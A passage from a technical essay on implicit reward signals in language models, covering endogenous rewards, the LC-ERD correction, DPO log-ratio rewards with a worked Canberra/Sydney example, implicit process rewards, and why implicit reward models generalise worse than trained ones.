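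The training may have worked by making solutions start more conventionally. In the sample Li and colleagues print, the base model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a clear solution. Their results table compares the trained model only with the base model. A comparison with the base model's most likely answers would show how much of the gain required training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for familiar but false or harmful statements.

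Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, try to correct this weakness, objecting that the endogenous reward measures likelihood rather than sound reasoning. They sample several solutions, keep those that pass a check, and build a consensus from them. Then they shape the endogenous reward with the potential

Φ(s) = V(s) − βD(s),

where D(s) measures how far the current policy is from the consensus and β is a weight. The V in the potential cancels the V in the endogenous reward, which leaves

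log π(a|s) + β[D(s) − γD(s′)].

The correction therefore removes the only component that distinguished the endogenous reward from a log-probability. If D were fixed and zero at the end of the text, the remaining bonus could not change which answers are best, by the shaping theorem. But D changes as the policy learns, so the theorem does not apply directly during training. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of 8.5% to 14.2% over standard endogenous rewards. Much of this gain probably comes from the check on sampled solutions and from a separate loss that pulls the logits towards the consensus.

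### Rewards relative to a reference model

Other methods compare two models instead of reading one model's logits. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, where people have marked the one they prefer. Its implicit reward for a token is the log-ratio

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)),

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before preference training, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from it.

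This penalty takes the place of the entropy bonus in the agent's objective. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log-ratio then equals

r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

which is the advantage, or the true reward shaped with its own value function. Over a complete answer, the log-ratios add up to the answer's true reward minus V(s₀).

Suppose the model in the example had started with a 10% chance of "Canberra" and a 90% chance of "Sydney", and preference training changed these to 30% and 70%. With β = 1, the log-ratio is log 3 = 1.10 for "Canberra" and log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for "Sydney". The correct answer has the higher reward, although the model still gives the wrong one more often.

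The same probabilities therefore lead to opposite rankings, depending on what we assume about training. "Sydney" has the higher reward if the model was rewarded for entropy, while "Canberra" does if it was penalised for diverging from the reference model. We can't tell which assumption is right from the final model's behaviour, but we can from the record of how developers trained it.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes the part of an answer's likelihood that was there before preference training, such as the advantage of common wording. The free constants in the logits also drop out, but only because the log-ratio uses normalised probabilities, so they would drop out of log π alone as well.

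Two ambiguities remain:

- The level of reward for each prompt is unknown. True rewards of 1.35 and 0 for the two answers would train the same model as 11.35 and 10.
- The data do not determine how an answer's reward divides among its tokens. People compared complete answers to the same prompt, and any shaping term cancels from that comparison.

Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless found informative token rewards. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model were distinctive at both errors. This shows where preference training changed the model's probabilities, but not that the reward belongs to those tokens, because a penalty at the end of the summary would have fitted the same preferences. The evidence is also limited to a handful of examples.

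The sign of a log-ratio doesn't indicate quality either. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own answers is zero before training and negative once the trained model differs from the reference. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so even those answers tend to lose implicit reward during DPO.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, uses log-ratios to score the steps of a solution. The training data are labeled only for whether each complete solution is correct. If the true reward arrives only at the end, the ideal log-ratio for an earlier step is V(s′) − V(s), which measures how much the step improves the prospects of success. This is useful for guiding a model, but it differs from the step's true reward, which is zero.

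The log-ratio can't represent the overall level of reward for a prompt, even when the labels rate single solutions instead of comparing answers. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the average of exp(total log-ratio/β) over the reference model's answers is always 1. If every answer to an easy question were equally good, all their log-ratios would be zero, just as they would be if every answer were equally bad.

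Log-ratio rewards also tend to generalise worse than those of a separately trained reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes this to reliance on superficial cues in the tokens. When training raises the log-ratio of one answer, the effect on another answer depends partly on whether the two use the same tokens, so a paraphrase may gain little. Zhou and Li's results on RMGAP fit this explanation. They tested two 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3, and the one trained as a reward model chose the right answer in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO version.
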